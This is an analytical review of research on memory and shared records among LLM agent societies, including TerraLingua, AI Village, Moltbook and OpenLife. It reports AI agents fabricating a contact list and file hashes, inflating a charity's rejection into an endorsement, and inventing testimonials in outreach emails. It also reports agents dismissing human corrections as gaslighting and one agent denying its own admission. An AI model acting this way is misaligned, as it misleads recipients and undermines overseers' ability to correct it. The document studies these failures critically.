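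*TerraLingua* concludes that culture grows when agents store memory in the world rather than when they see more of their own past. Agents with a long memory did die out sooner and write less, but they also had the deepest lineages in the table. The paper's discussion also calls the lineages in the version without motivation shallow, although their depth of 152 is not far below the core version's 175. With five runs per version, the evidence that artifacts affect how agents live together seems stronger than the evidence for a single ideal balance of memory and motivation.

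### The AI Anthropologist

A single run can produce thousands of artifacts, too many to analyse by hand, so the researchers used language models, which they call the AI Anthropologist, to read the logs after each run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled what agents and groups did, using a fixed list of terms such as "altruism" and "deception", and had to support each label with a quote from the log. The AI Anthropologist then checked the labels against the log in a second pass. Sonnet also rated how novel each artifact was, from 0 to 5, compared with everything written before it, and the researchers averaged five such ratings.

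A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reconstructed the lineages. For each new artifact, it received the text, the maker's reasoning, memory and observations, and a list of possible ancestors. It gave each proposed link a confidence between 0 and 1, and the researchers used only links with a confidence of 0.7 or higher to calculate lineage depth.

The inert version provides a rough check on this method. Its agents could not read any artifact, yet the longest chains the model found still averaged 51 links. Some of these links may be mistakes, and others may be real, because agents could remember what they had just written or hear about an artifact in a message. Each agent has up to 100 turns, so one agent could have written a chain of 51 by itself, but a chain of 175 must involve at least two agents if the links are correct. Lineage depth alone is therefore weak evidence that later agents read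 what earlier ones wrote, though the difference between 51 and 175 suggests that reading made the chains longer.

An artifact can receive a high novelty rating because it was made early. "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because it was among the first artifacts in its run. Early artifacts make up a larger share of the total in populations that die early, which may partly explain why highly novel artifacts were more common in the abundance version (1.06 percent) than in the core version (0.21 percent). It cannot be the whole explanation, because the creative populations died even sooner and only 0.19 percent of their artifacts were highly novel.

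*TerraLingua* states that the researchers compared the AI Anthropologist's analyses with human assessments, but it does not report how well they agreed. Cognizant's own account of the project, *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026), gives no figures either. Repeated ratings and a second pass can reduce random errors, but not a consistent bias in the model. Survival times and artifact counts do not have this problem because they come directly from the simulator.

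### A store in which text decays

Artifacts in TerraLingua can last forever without upkeep, but those in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) cannot. In the latter, three agents shared a store in which each text had a name, called a key. The agents could also send each other messages, but they had no private memory. At the start of each cycle, every agent received only a list of tools and two short prompts, which told it to explore and play and to continue its work.

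After each cycle, the program replaced some letters and digits in the stored texts and messages. The probability of corruption depended on the age of a text, *a*, measured in cycles:

*p*(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(*a* − 10)))

This is about 3 percent after three cycles, 50 percent after ten, and 95 percent just before the sixteenth, when the program deleted the text. Adding a new paragraph did not protect the old ones, because each addition had its own age. To keep an idea for longer, an agent had to read it in time and write it out again.

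Jones and Hauert ran this world ten times for 100 cycles each. Five runs used two Kimi agents and one Gemini agent, and the other five used one each of Claude, Kimi and Gemini. The agents invented stories, places and characters, and their ways of managing the store fell into three broad groups.

| Strategy | Runs | What agents did | Text never read again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulators | 4 | Kept adding to a few large texts | 2 to 9% |
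| Writers | 4 | Wrote a new set of texts each cycle and read them in the next | 5 to 31% |
| Explorers | 2 | Created hundreds of texts with descriptive names | 36 to 43% |

To find out whether anything survived beyond the sixteen-cycle limit, Jones and Hauert looked for distinctive words that spanned at least 20 cycles without a gap of more than ten. They excluded words that appeared in more than one run, since the models might come up with those anyway. Many names passed this test, and some lasted for almost an entire run. By then, the program had deleted the text in which those names first appeared, so agents must have passed them on by writing them again.

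They also split each run's text into short passages, converted these into embeddings, and looked for sequences of topics that returned after more than 15 cycles. All ten runs had more of this repetition than shuffled versions of the same text. This is weaker evidence of a lasting culture than the names are, because some agents wrote an overview, a scene and a reflection in every cycle, and a fixed template could also produce repeating sequences.

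Jones and Hauert acknowledge that they cannot attribute these habits to decay, because they did not run the same world without it. Agents with no memory might maintain a shared record even without decay, especially when the prompt tells them to continue earlier work. But the experiment shows that a group can keep a name in use after every original copy is gone.

### Finding, reading and acting

An artifact carries memory from one agent to another only if the later agent finds it, reads it and acts on it. Storage alone is not enough, as with Rajiv's unused record of the election.

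Finding a text becomes harder as texts pile up. In the decaying store, the number of keys grew to around 100 in runs without Claude and over 150 in runs with it, but the three agents together opened only about eight per cycle. They made the search easier by putting the cycle number in key names. An agent whose prompt began with "Cycle 48" could look for "cycle_47_summary". In TerraLingua, agents found texts mostly by walking into them. An artifact reached about 41 percent of agents in the community it came from, but only 6 percent of those outside it. The gap is partly due to how the researchers identified communities, which was by who met, exchanged messages and traded artifacts.

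Seeing an artifact may do more to make agents reuse technology than hearing about it. The glossary site Envisioning describes SwarmWorld, an August 2026 simulation in which most technology reuse began when agents observed existing artifacts, not when they communicated.

An agent may also use a text without opening it. The two groups of explorers in Jones and Hauert's experiment left more than a third of their writing unread, but the list of keys, which named the entries, made up 36 percent of the text that entered one group's context windows and 43 percent of the other's. Each name stayed intact until the program deleted its entry, so the agents could treat the list as a summary of their world.

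It is harder to show that an agent acted on what it read. In one TerraLingua run, an agent left markers along a path, and later agents used them to find their way and locate food. This seems to meet all three conditions. Many agents also left farewell notes near the end of their lives. Cognizant describes these as legacy markers but does not report that any agent changed its behaviour after reading one. The agents' awareness of death is less surprising given that the program told them on every turn how long they had left.

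The best way to establish an artifact's effect is to remove it from a copy of the world and see whether later agents behave differently. The inert version did this for all artifacts at once. Nobody did it for the path markers alone, so the later agents might have found the food without them.

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) draws on a record of what each agent could see before it acted. The record covers thousands of agents that used a small public wiki to help each other pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Simple models in which agents copy what is in front of them reproduced how agents gathered on pages, which elements they used in their names, and how each page came to be consistent within itself but unlike the others. Text left by earlier agents can thus shape the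 behaviour of later ones even when nobody designed it to do so. However, matching the overall pattern does not prove that every agent copied.

### From storage to cumulative culture

*TerraLingua* claims that its agents went beyond reusing texts and developed cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it inherited. Drawing on research about human culture, it says this requires agents to pass things on faithfully, keep beneficial changes, and refine or recombine what they have.

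Faithful copying takes agents almost no effort in TerraLingua, because the program preserves every character of a text until an agent edits or destroys it or its set lifespan ends. In the decaying store, agents had to reconstruct old ideas from damaged text. Jones and Hauert see this as support for the anthropologist Dan Sperber's view that culture does not need perfect copies. He argues that people rebuild an idea each time they pass it on, and that the ideas that last are the ones people tend to rebuild in similar ways. The surviving names fit this view, but a name can stay the same while the story around it changes completely. A survival guide would be a harder test, since one wrong coordinate could make it useless.

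There is fairly good evidence that agents combined earlier artifacts into new ones. One TerraLingua artifact, "trait_strategies_guide", summarized separate guides for agents with different personalities and suggested how each type could contribute. In another lineage, agents combined earlier notes into a "comprehensive survival guide" and then expanded it. Later texts in these examples name earlier ones or reuse their content, which is evidence beyond the AI Anthropologist's confidence scores.

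There is much less evidence that agents kept improvements. The researchers measured the complexity of artifacts by adding up scores for rare words, resistance to compression, unpredictability and nested grammar, so a rambling manifesto could score higher than a short, accurate map of the food. The creative version had the highest average complexity, 0.73 against 0.68 for the core version, but its populations died out too soon to build on many generations of work. If the guides had improved agents' chances of survival, one would expect populations that could read them to outlive those that could not.

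Copying does not ensure improvement either, because agents may copy the wrong things. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared language model agents with human participants and two search algorithms in a task where players guess positions to find a hidden peak. The language model agents copied others more than any other group, but those that copied more did not do much better (*r* = 0.25). For the two algorithms, the correlation between copying and payoff was 0.87 to 0.90. The language model agents seem to have given too little weight to payoffs when copying positions. In SwarmWorld, sharing gave societies a broader range of technologies, but agents searching alone remained competitive at producing the single best one.

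A more direct test of improvement would place new agents in identical worlds with early artifacts from a run, late artifacts from the same run, or no artifacts. If culture had accumulated, the agents with late artifacts should find more food or live longer than the others. The first two groups should have the same number of texts, so that any advantage of the late artifacts comes from their content.

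Whether improvements last also depends on who decides which texts to keep. Any agent that reaches an artifact in TerraLingua can rewrite or destroy it. In the decaying store, an idea survives if some agent chooses to write it out again, which favours ideas that agents notice and like to repeat, whether or not they are useful. Designers of shared memory can select texts in other ways. A program could keep the texts that score best on some measure, but this works only as well as the measure. A person could approve each record before it is shared, which takes time but allows her to reject false ones. If the system also stores each record's source and earlier versions, someone can later find out why it survived and restore what it replaced.

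## What a real-world account adds to persistence

A survival guide in TerraLingua lasts because the researchers' program stores it. When an agent publishes a page on GitHub, a service where programmers keep code and host small websites, a company outside the experiment stores the page, and strangers can read and act on it.

Suppose Ana wants people to know that the bakery closes on Mondays. In a closed town, she pins a notice to the billboard in the square. With her own real-world GitHub account, she can publish the same words as a web page.

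| Question | Notice on the billboard | Page on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The experimenters | GitHub, and anyone who saved a copy |
| Can the run start again? | Yes, from any saved state | Only Ana's part of it |
| Who can read it and answer? | Agents in the town | Anyone online |
| What shows that Ana wrote it? | The simulator's log | A login that her operators may also have |
| Who pays? | The experimenters | Her operators, and sometimes donors or customers |
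| What can nobody undo? | Nothing | Whatever readers did because of it |
| Who can end her access? | The experimenters | Her operators or GitHub |

### From the billboard to the web page

A simulator stores a notice and everything that follows from it, whereas the state around a real web page is spread across separate services. In AI Village, a project that gives agents accounts on real services, the agents raised money for charity in the spring of 2026. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that the campaign's GitHub page showed a live total from two donation services. To reconstruct the campaign's complete state, a researcher would need data from GitHub, both donation services and the forum, none of which has to provide it.

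Because an agent's state is scattered, its operators also cannot truly reset it, as Choi and colleagues could when they ran copies of Smallville with and without the flu article. Ana's operators could restore her memory file to last week's version, but people would still have read her page. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes how this limits research. During a contest to sell merchandise, the agent Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a series of interface errors in its memory and came to expect that its next misclick would also be a bug. Each model had only one instance with one history, so Tekofsky cannot tell whether a fresh copy would have developed the same expectation.

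The people who can respond to an agent's account may matter more than the agent itself. AI Village's agents raised about $2,000 in 2025 and only $510 in 2026, although the later models were more capable. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, since most of the 2025 donations came from people who were following the agents and fewer people followed them the next year. A closed simulated town has no such audience unless the experimenters create one.

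A simulator correctly records which agent took each action, but GitHub can check only that someone logged in with Ana's credentials. If her operators also have those credentials, the page cannot show whether Ana wrote what is on it, or whether a person told her to write it.

An agent can correct a page it has published, but the correction reaches only readers who return to it. In *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, the agent gemini-3-1-pro first gave the previous year's total as $232, a figure from another agent's page. It later edited the post to give the real total of about $1,984. Emails are even harder to correct. Tekofsky reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 unsolicited emails in 2025, of which only dozens reached anyone. AI Digest, which runs the project, now requires agents to request approval before they contact strangers. It introduced this rule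 after seeing that agents often overestimated how much their messages would help the recipients, or did not consider whether they would help at all.

An agent can lose access to a real-world account it still remembers, or forget one it can still access. According to the timeline on AI Digest's website, Twitter suspended Gemini's account in June 2025 after the agent accidentally posted its password. The suspension did not affect the agent's memory. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the opposite case, in which an agent drops its Twitter account from its memory and never tweets again. The account and its old posts stay online, and the agent keeps running.

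Emergence World's towns receive outside data, but most of what their residents do has effects only inside the towns. When residents vote to delete someone, the deletion is permanent only because Emergence AI's program enforces it. The company ran each town several times from the same starting point, but a town that receives outside data will receive different data next month. To repeat a run exactly, the company would have to store all the incoming data and play it back.

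### AI Village

AI Digest, a charity-funded research initiative, started AI Village in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours a day. Binksmith's June 2026 account lists over 15 agents running for four hours each weekday, and a later copy in the AI Village newsletter changes the hours to eight. The latest count, from the outside observer Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, is 27 agents running eight hours a day. Computing and infrastructure cost about $10,000 a month when the agents ran for four hours a day.

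The models come from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google account with email and documents, a GitHub account, and access to a group chat. AI Digest usually sets a new goal on Monday, such as organizing an event or building a website, and sends one to four more messages during the week. Until the summer of 2025, viewers could also write in the chat, where they helped, distracted and sometimes trolled the agents.

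At every step, the program gives the model standing instructions, the agent's whole memory file, and the most recent events. After about 40 actions, such as clicks and messages, the program prompts the agent to consolidate, which means deciding what to keep from the current session and writing it down. The program appends this entry to the memory file and starts a new session with an otherwise empty record of events. If the file exceeds a maximum length, the agent must rewrite the whole file to shorten it.

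A rewritten file contains summaries of summaries. If each rewrite had a 90 percent chance of keeping a given detail, the chance that the detail survived *n* rewrites would be

*P*(*n*) = 0.9^*n*

or about 35 percent after ten. Real rewrites are less even than this, since an agent will probably keep its current goal every time and drop a minor remark at once. AI Digest also sets a minimum length, so an agent cannot reduce its past to a few lines. One of the agents, Claude Opus 4.5, described the effect in a line that Kozobarich quotes: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

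This is almost the reverse of Smallville's memory stream, which keeps every record and shows the model a few of them. A Village agent sees everything in its memory file, but the file lacks whatever the last rewrite left out. The agent can still ask another model about a range of dates, and that model answers from the chat transcript of that period. However, the agent has to suspect that it has forgotten something before it can use this tool, and an agent whose memory file no longer mentions its Twitter account has no reason to ask about it.

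### Records that agents seldom reread

The Village's agents have left behind many artifacts. In 2025 they built personal websites, a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and a daily word puzzle. They also opened merchandise stores and wrote newsletters, one of which gained 98 subscribers in a week. They wrote each other onboarding guides, lists of lessons learned and a playbook for getting out of recurring problems, and they left handoff notes, essays and poems for their own later sessions.

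Kozobarich, who followed the project's daily runs, found that the agents seldom went back to these records. They wrote guides but did not point new agents to them, and they rediscovered lessons they had already written down. Of the three steps of finding, reading and acting on a record, the agents mostly failed at reading. The one kind of record they used reliably was the memory file, which the program loads for them. A document on GitHub or Google Drive is useful only if an agent's memory file mentions it or another agent points to it.

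Kozobarich's finding is a field observer's judgement and doesn't measure how often agents opened each document. AI Digest has released over a year of transcripts, so counting this should be possible. The count would also show whether the few documents that agents reopened included the useful ones. If so, a large unread archive would matter less.

On 25 May 2026, AI Digest's staff gave the agents a day to work on the problem themselves. The agents could not change the program but could set up storage outside it. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), many settled on the same design, a short memory file that pointed to a larger store on GitHub. Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly cut its file from about 7,000 words to 500. A language model wrote this account, and the 500-word figure is hard to reconcile with the 7,500-character minimum for rewrites that another agent encountered that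 day. The agents' agreement on a design is also less striking because they could read each other's messages and AI Digest had advised them to research the state of the art.

The design makes the account part of the agent's memory. If GitHub suspended the account, the agent would start its next session with a short file pointing to a store it could no longer open. In Smallville, only the experimenters could remove an agent's memories.

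The agents also discussed why a stored rule so often fails to change behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rule in its memory to check whether it had already sent a message, yet it sent the same feedback to other agents twice. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves" and that it should turn them into steps to carry out at fixed points. To prevent duplicates, GPT-5.5 wrote a script that required a short note before each chat message. This is closer to a rule that a program enforces, like the requirement in Emergence World to vote at the town hall. But the agents were not allowed to change the surrounding program, so they presumably still had to remember to run the script. The goal ended after a day, so there is no evidence in the account that the new stores stayed in use.

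### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has more than two million registered agents and a public archive that keeps every post, so one might expect its agents to eventually develop some common memory. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, collected its posts and comments from the launch in late January to 8 February 2026 and looked for socialization, which they define as a change in an agent's behaviour that comes from sustained interaction with other agents.

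They first measured how far each agent's writing changed. They took agents with at least ten posts, split each agent's posts into an early and a late half, and averaged the embeddings in each half to get two directions, *c*_early and *c*_late. The agent's drift was then

*D* = 1 − cos(*c*_early, *c*_late)

Drift was modest, and smallest for the agents that posted most. Some of that difference would appear even if all agents were equally steady, because averages over more posts contain less noise. The agents did not drift in a common direction or towards the site-wide average.

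Moltbook's agents also did not seem to learn from each other's reactions. Li and colleagues compared each batch of ten posts with the next and found that agents moved no closer to their own most popular posts than they would have if the scores had been random. Commenting on a post also had no detectable effect on what an agent wrote afterwards. These findings are compatible with those of De Marzo and colleagues, who studied a wiki where copying explained much of what agents did. The wiki agents had the text in front of them when they copied it, whereas Li and colleagues looked for an effect over as many as 20 later posts, when the text had probably left the context window. Moltbook's agents therefore showed little sign of influence through memory, as distinct from influence through the context window.

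To look for shared knowledge, Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments. Five of those drew comments that named a user or post, and only one drew valid references. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable consensus to "the absence of shared social memory".

That explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues did not test it, since they had no version of Moltbook with a shared memory to compare. The thirty posts may also have gone unanswered only because nobody noticed them among tens of thousands a day. The period was twelve days, which is short for a community to settle on its famous members. It is also unclear what Li and colleagues count as memory, because their comparison of platforms marks Smallville's agents as having none.

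They also state that no human users take part in the interaction, but they do not measure how often owners told their agents what to post. The low drift could therefore have several explanations. An agent may write about the same subject every day because its model tends to repeat subjects, because its stored instructions never change, or because its owner keeps asking for the same thing. The comment counts also suggest that some accounts were simple posting loops. Nine accounts wrote about 40 percent of all comments, and the busiest would have averaged one every six seconds if it ran for all twelve days. Such a loop would not adapt to its neighbours, whatever memory they shared.

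### OpenLife

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) has far fewer agents but documents their memories and accounts much better. Its six agents, on four models, had been running for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026. They had no assigned task, but they could post online, run websites and try to earn money. Each had a budget for model calls and would stop if the budget ran out.

Each agent's memory is a network of short statements. A language model judges whether two statements are related, how, and how strongly. Background processes condense the network into a few files, including one in which the agent describes who it is. After about ten weeks, the network of an agent called sami had 2,690 connected nodes. In a test with twelve questions, searching the network gave slightly more relevant answers than giving the model an index of everything (2.53 against 2.36 out of 3). The difference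 in quality means little with so few questions, but the search used 721 tokens per question, compared with 20,226 for the index.

The agents do reread some of their notes, because the program inserts the distilled files every time they wake. Early on, sami woke every five minutes through the night and spent most of its daily budget on reading its diary and going back to sleep. Masumori and colleagues lengthened the interval, and sami rewrote its self-description around the message "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here." This is a handoff note like those in the Village, except that the program inserts it every time sami wakes.

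Over the weeks, what the agents wrote on their own became easier to tell apart, while in conversation they still sounded alike. Separate memories may have caused this, but the agents did not all run on the same model, and the researchers changed the program several times during that period. Two of the agents used the same Claude model, and two others used the same Gemini model. If each pair also grew apart, that would be better evidence for the effect of memory, but Masumori and colleagues do not report the pairs separately.

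Changes to the agents' instructions also make the rise in self-started activity harder to interpret. The original prompt described each agent as a personal assistant and ruled out independent goals such as self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life. Messages that weren't replies to anyone then became much more common. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which behavior emerged on its own and which they had prompted.

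Websites ask for phone numbers and use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out, so the researchers had to create accounts for the agents and repair failures. The agents also needed a way to recognize each other as continuing agents rather than people typing prompts into a model. They did this partly by signing one another's memory hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file does. A signed hash can therefore show that an agent's memory matches the version its peers approved earlier, but not that the memory is true or that no person wrote it.

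Agreement among peers can also mislead, because they may all be relying on the same evidence. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) gave six agents persistent storage and exposed them to outside requests. Kozobarich describes a case in which two agents rightly refused a manipulative request. Both relied on the same sign of identity, which an outsider might have compromised, and then took their agreement as confirmation. If each agent had stored that conclusion, a later reader would have found two matching records based on one piece of evidence.

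OpenLife's agents also began storing a level of trust for each contact after one of them acted on an unsolicited email without checking the sender. Smallville was friendly, so its agents had little use for such a record.

None of the six agents could cover its own costs. They started with $600, which ran out before any agent had earned it back, and from 9 May the researchers provided $15 a day. In June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that sami had compiled and published, the first income any of the agents had earned without an assignment. If the allowance ended, sami would stop running, but the book would stay on sale until someone who controlled the account or the platform took it down.

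## False memories and false records, in simulations and outside them

Sami's book would stay on sale even if its contents were inaccurate. Errors in an agent's memory file can persist in the same way, because the program that loads the file does not check whether each line is true.

Suppose Ana misremembers the bakery's closing day as Tuesday and writes that in her file. She tells Ruth, whose program stores it too. A new neighbour who asks both of them takes their agreement as proof, although both answers come from one mistake. Comparing the two files would not expose the mistake, so someone would have to go to the bakery on a Tuesday to see whether it is open.

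### How errors get into memory

Park and colleagues found that Smallville's agents most often went wrong by failing to retrieve a relevant memory, embellishing one, or speaking too formally. Tom was unsure whether there was a party at Isabella's café because he failed to retrieve the relevant memory, so a better search could have removed his doubt. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a book by the eighteenth-century economist Adam Smith. That detail probably came from the model's training rather than from her memory stream, so a better search might not have prevented the error.

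Agents rarely made things up in the interviews about which other agents they knew, doing so in 6 of 453 answers. Invented answers do more damage if they go back into memory. *Project Sid* gives the example of a villager who is eating nothing but says "a bagel" when asked what he is eating. His answer is included in later prompts, so he believes he no longer needs to find food.

Even a low error rate adds up if nothing removes the errors. Suppose each stored answer has a probability *ε* of being false, independently of the others. The chance that a memory contains at least one false answer after *n* answers is then

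*P*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*

At Smallville's rate of 6 false answers in 453, the chance of at least one false answer reaches 50 percent after 52 answers. The formula probably understates the problem, because one false record can lead to others, as in the bagel example.

The bagel and the pickaxe that Abby promises Bob but never hands over are hypothetical examples, but *Project Sid* did test a remedy, a module that compares the result an agent expected from an action with what happened. In the test, 25 agents were placed too far apart to interact and given half an hour to collect items. Agents with the full design found 17 different items on average, and those without the module found fewer. The test counted items rather than false beliefs, so it supports the remedy only indirectly. The module also needs something to compare the expected result against, such as Minecraft's data on whether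 Bob has a pickaxe.

Shortening an accurate record can make it false. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how o3, an agent in the AI Village, proposed a placeholder name and password when it got stuck creating a Twitter account. If a later rewrite of its memory drops the word "placeholder", the invented name looks like a real one. Tekofsky checked how often the agents forgot that they had made up such data, and o3 stood out. Kozobarich notices a similar loss of doubt in the agents' summaries, which can keep a claim that an agent checked a document thoroughly but drop any uncertainty about the check.

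### The contact list that never existed

In spring 2025, the Village's agents were trying to organize an event where 100 people would celebrate a story the agents had written. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list.

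Several people told the agents that the list had never existed, but they kept looking. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a summary written by a language model, adds that o3 reported hashes for files that weren't there. Eventually Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk.

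The failed searches could not settle whether the list had ever existed, because a search for a lost file would also find nothing. The empty file and the agents' own notes gave them more reason to believe that it had. The agents also came to believe that they had lost sign-ups for the event. An organizer told them that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". The four memory files seemed to be independent evidence of the loss, although they all had the same source.

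The agents did not always remember real work for as long as they remembered the imaginary list. Gemini 2.5 Pro made art for the story, never managed to get it into the slides, and forgot that it existed. AI Village's staff write that they are still exploring why only some information enters the agents' collective memory. The list may have lasted because all four agents kept discussing it, which gave each of them repeated chances to write it down.

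Accounts differ on how the episode ended. The staff report that the agents recognized that the list had never existed. Kozobarich describes what is probably the same episode, though she doesn't name the document. In her account, the agents took the human correction as gaslighting and cited the logs of their search, which proved only that they had searched. An agent called Opus 4.5 (Claude Code) later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

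If the document was the contact list, that agent had no experience of the search and would have had to work from other agents' records. AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)*, a model-written profile, dates its arrival to January 2026, seven months after the event, and credits it with more than ten historical documents in a single day. The history presents a mistake as an act of independence, and a newcomer who read it could learn to distrust the people who had been right.

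### A refusal that became an endorsement

The contact list mostly wasted the agents' own time, but in October 2025 a false claim went out to other organizations. AI Digest had asked the agents to reduce global poverty, and Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Several Claude agents emailed charities about the tool. Tekofsky reports that only Heifer International answered, rejecting it in two separate replies.

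Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer's polite refusal showed it had read and reviewed the tool. Claude told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which counted as "social proof". According to Kozobarich, the agents then recorded this endorsement in memory as an essential part of all future outreach.

The claim grew as the agents wrote more emails. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speeds, although o3 had done the testing. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and invented one or two more organizations that it said were about to join. In the most inflated version that Kozobarich quotes, Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of over 100 million people.

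Opus 4.1 had a correct record of what had happened. Its memory file contained both the rejection and the claim of social proof, and the program included that file in every prompt. Opus still later wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning and suggests "doublethink", in which a model holds two contradictory beliefs without noticing. The agents that handled refunds for Mishra and Mishra had a milder form of this problem, often retrieving the right amount but not acting on it.

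The agents also exaggerated without a false record. In November, they promoted a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts. No one had misread a refusal this time, yet most of the Claude agents began inventing things after five to ten emails. Opus wrote that many teachers were already using the game as a warm-up, and Sonnet 3.7 supplied made-up testimonials. Since the models apparently tend to embellish promotional emails, the record about Heifer probably mattered more for the content of the exaggerations, because it led several agents to exaggerate about the same charity. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, sent only seven emails, and they were truthful.

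### An experiment on collective false memory

In the Village, it is hard to separate the group's influence from a model's own habits. Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested this influence directly in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*. They call their subject the Mandela effect, after many people's mistaken belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

In one experiment, 13 models answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a conversation in which other agents all argued for the same plausible but wrong answer. In some trials, these agents had no set roles and supported one another with misleading evidence. In others, one proposed the wrong answer, one invented supporting details, one pointed to the majority, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in.

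To test memory, Xu and colleagues also had the key conclusions of the conversation condensed into a short summary of beliefs. The model then answered in a new conversation with only that summary. They measured how often it gave up a correct answer:

*σ* = (questions right alone but wrong afterwards) / (questions right alone)

The table gives this rate in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Group without roles, same conversation | Group without roles, from summary | Group with roles, same conversation |
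|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27 | 3 | 31 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15 | 11 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 37 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 53 | 22 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53 | 49 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62 | 85 | 99 |

Most models did better once they had only the summary, and GPT-5 recovered almost completely, but Llama 3.1-8B did worse. A summary of conclusions omits most of the conversation, so it may also omit whatever had made the model hesitate, although the experiment did not test this.

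The fourth combination, a group with roles followed by a summary, is missing from the table because the published figures conflict. GPT-5 answered 17.63 percent of the questions wrongly on its own, and Xu and colleagues report that it gave up only 1.67 percent of its correct answers in this condition. Even if it repeated all its original errors, its error rate should have been at most about 19 percent, but the reported rate is 39.33 percent. Ten of the 13 models exceed the equivalent limit in this condition, and none do in the other three. The claim that GPT-5 resists even an elaborate false story therefore needs checking.

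Larger groups were not always more persuasive. Without roles, the group's influence levelled off at about seven agents. With roles, it peaked at six, and with nine or more the model made fewer errors than it did alone. Xu and colleagues think a large, well-coordinated group makes the model suspicious. The mix of roles may also matter, since a group of nine cannot consist of only the same five agents.

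They tried two changes to the prompt. In cognitive anchoring, the model is told to settle on an answer from its own knowledge first and justify any departure from it. In source scrutiny, it is told to examine how the others are trying to persuade it. When GPT-4o faced a group without roles, anchoring reduced its rate from 46.0 to 17.8 percent, and scrutiny reduced it to 26.5 percent.

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1-8B on examples of successful resistance. This reduced the rate at which a group with roles misled it from 99.5 to 18.2 percent. But the model also began to dismiss groups that were right, and it gave up 38.5 percent of its correct answers when the rest of the group was arguing for them. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced that loss to 1.1 percent and kept the rate at which misleading groups succeeded at 21.5 percent.

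Anchoring would not have helped much with the contact list. The models in the experiment could already give the correct answers, but no model learns in training whether four agents compiled a mailing list in May 2025. Asking who had first mentioned the list would have been more useful, because the mentions could be traced back to o3.

The experiment also does not measure how far an error spreads through shared memory, since each model answered from its own summary and no other agent read it. Researchers could test this by putting a harmless false record in a shared store and counting how many agents repeat it and how many copy it into their own memories. They could then correct the original and count the false copies that remain.

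### Correcting a record

The Village's agents corrected one long-standing error quite thoroughly. They had believed that only administrators could turn on GitHub Pages, the feature that publishes a project as a website. According to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 discovered in February 2026 that whoever created a project could turn it on. A staff member confirmed this, and Opus published the agents' handbook that way. The working website proved the old belief wrong, a kind of proof that no search for the contact list could provide. Correcting the handbook took longer because the mistake had spread to 18 of its files, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed seven attempts to submit a correction to one section.

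An error is easier to fix before anyone else has read it. The same summary describes how Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that it had invented an eloquent quotation from a Substack commenter and replaced it with verified ones before publishing.

Human corrections without such proof did not always work. Kozobarich describes a game in which some agents were secretly saboteurs, and the others voted out Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, a staff member explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

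More suspicion would not solve the problem, because agents also give up true beliefs. In the same game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, and then denied having done so. Another agent produced the time-stamped logs, but the one that had first noticed the admission apologized for "amplifying unverified information". *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes a similar mix-up over a comment on Claude Opus 4.5's blog, which Opus reported having answered. Sonnet looked for the comment on its own blog, could not find it, and announced that it had discovered a "false completion".

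In both Smallville and the Village, a false record reaches the model in the same form as a true one. Smallville's retrieval score does not account for accuracy. The two differ in who can check a record. Park and colleagues could identify the six invented acquaintances because they had every agent's memory stream. AI Digest's staff could rule out the contact list because they could see what the agents had done. But only Heifer knew for certain whether it was using the benefits tool. The charities that received the emails could not see the rejection in Opus's memory file, so they would have had to ask Heifer.

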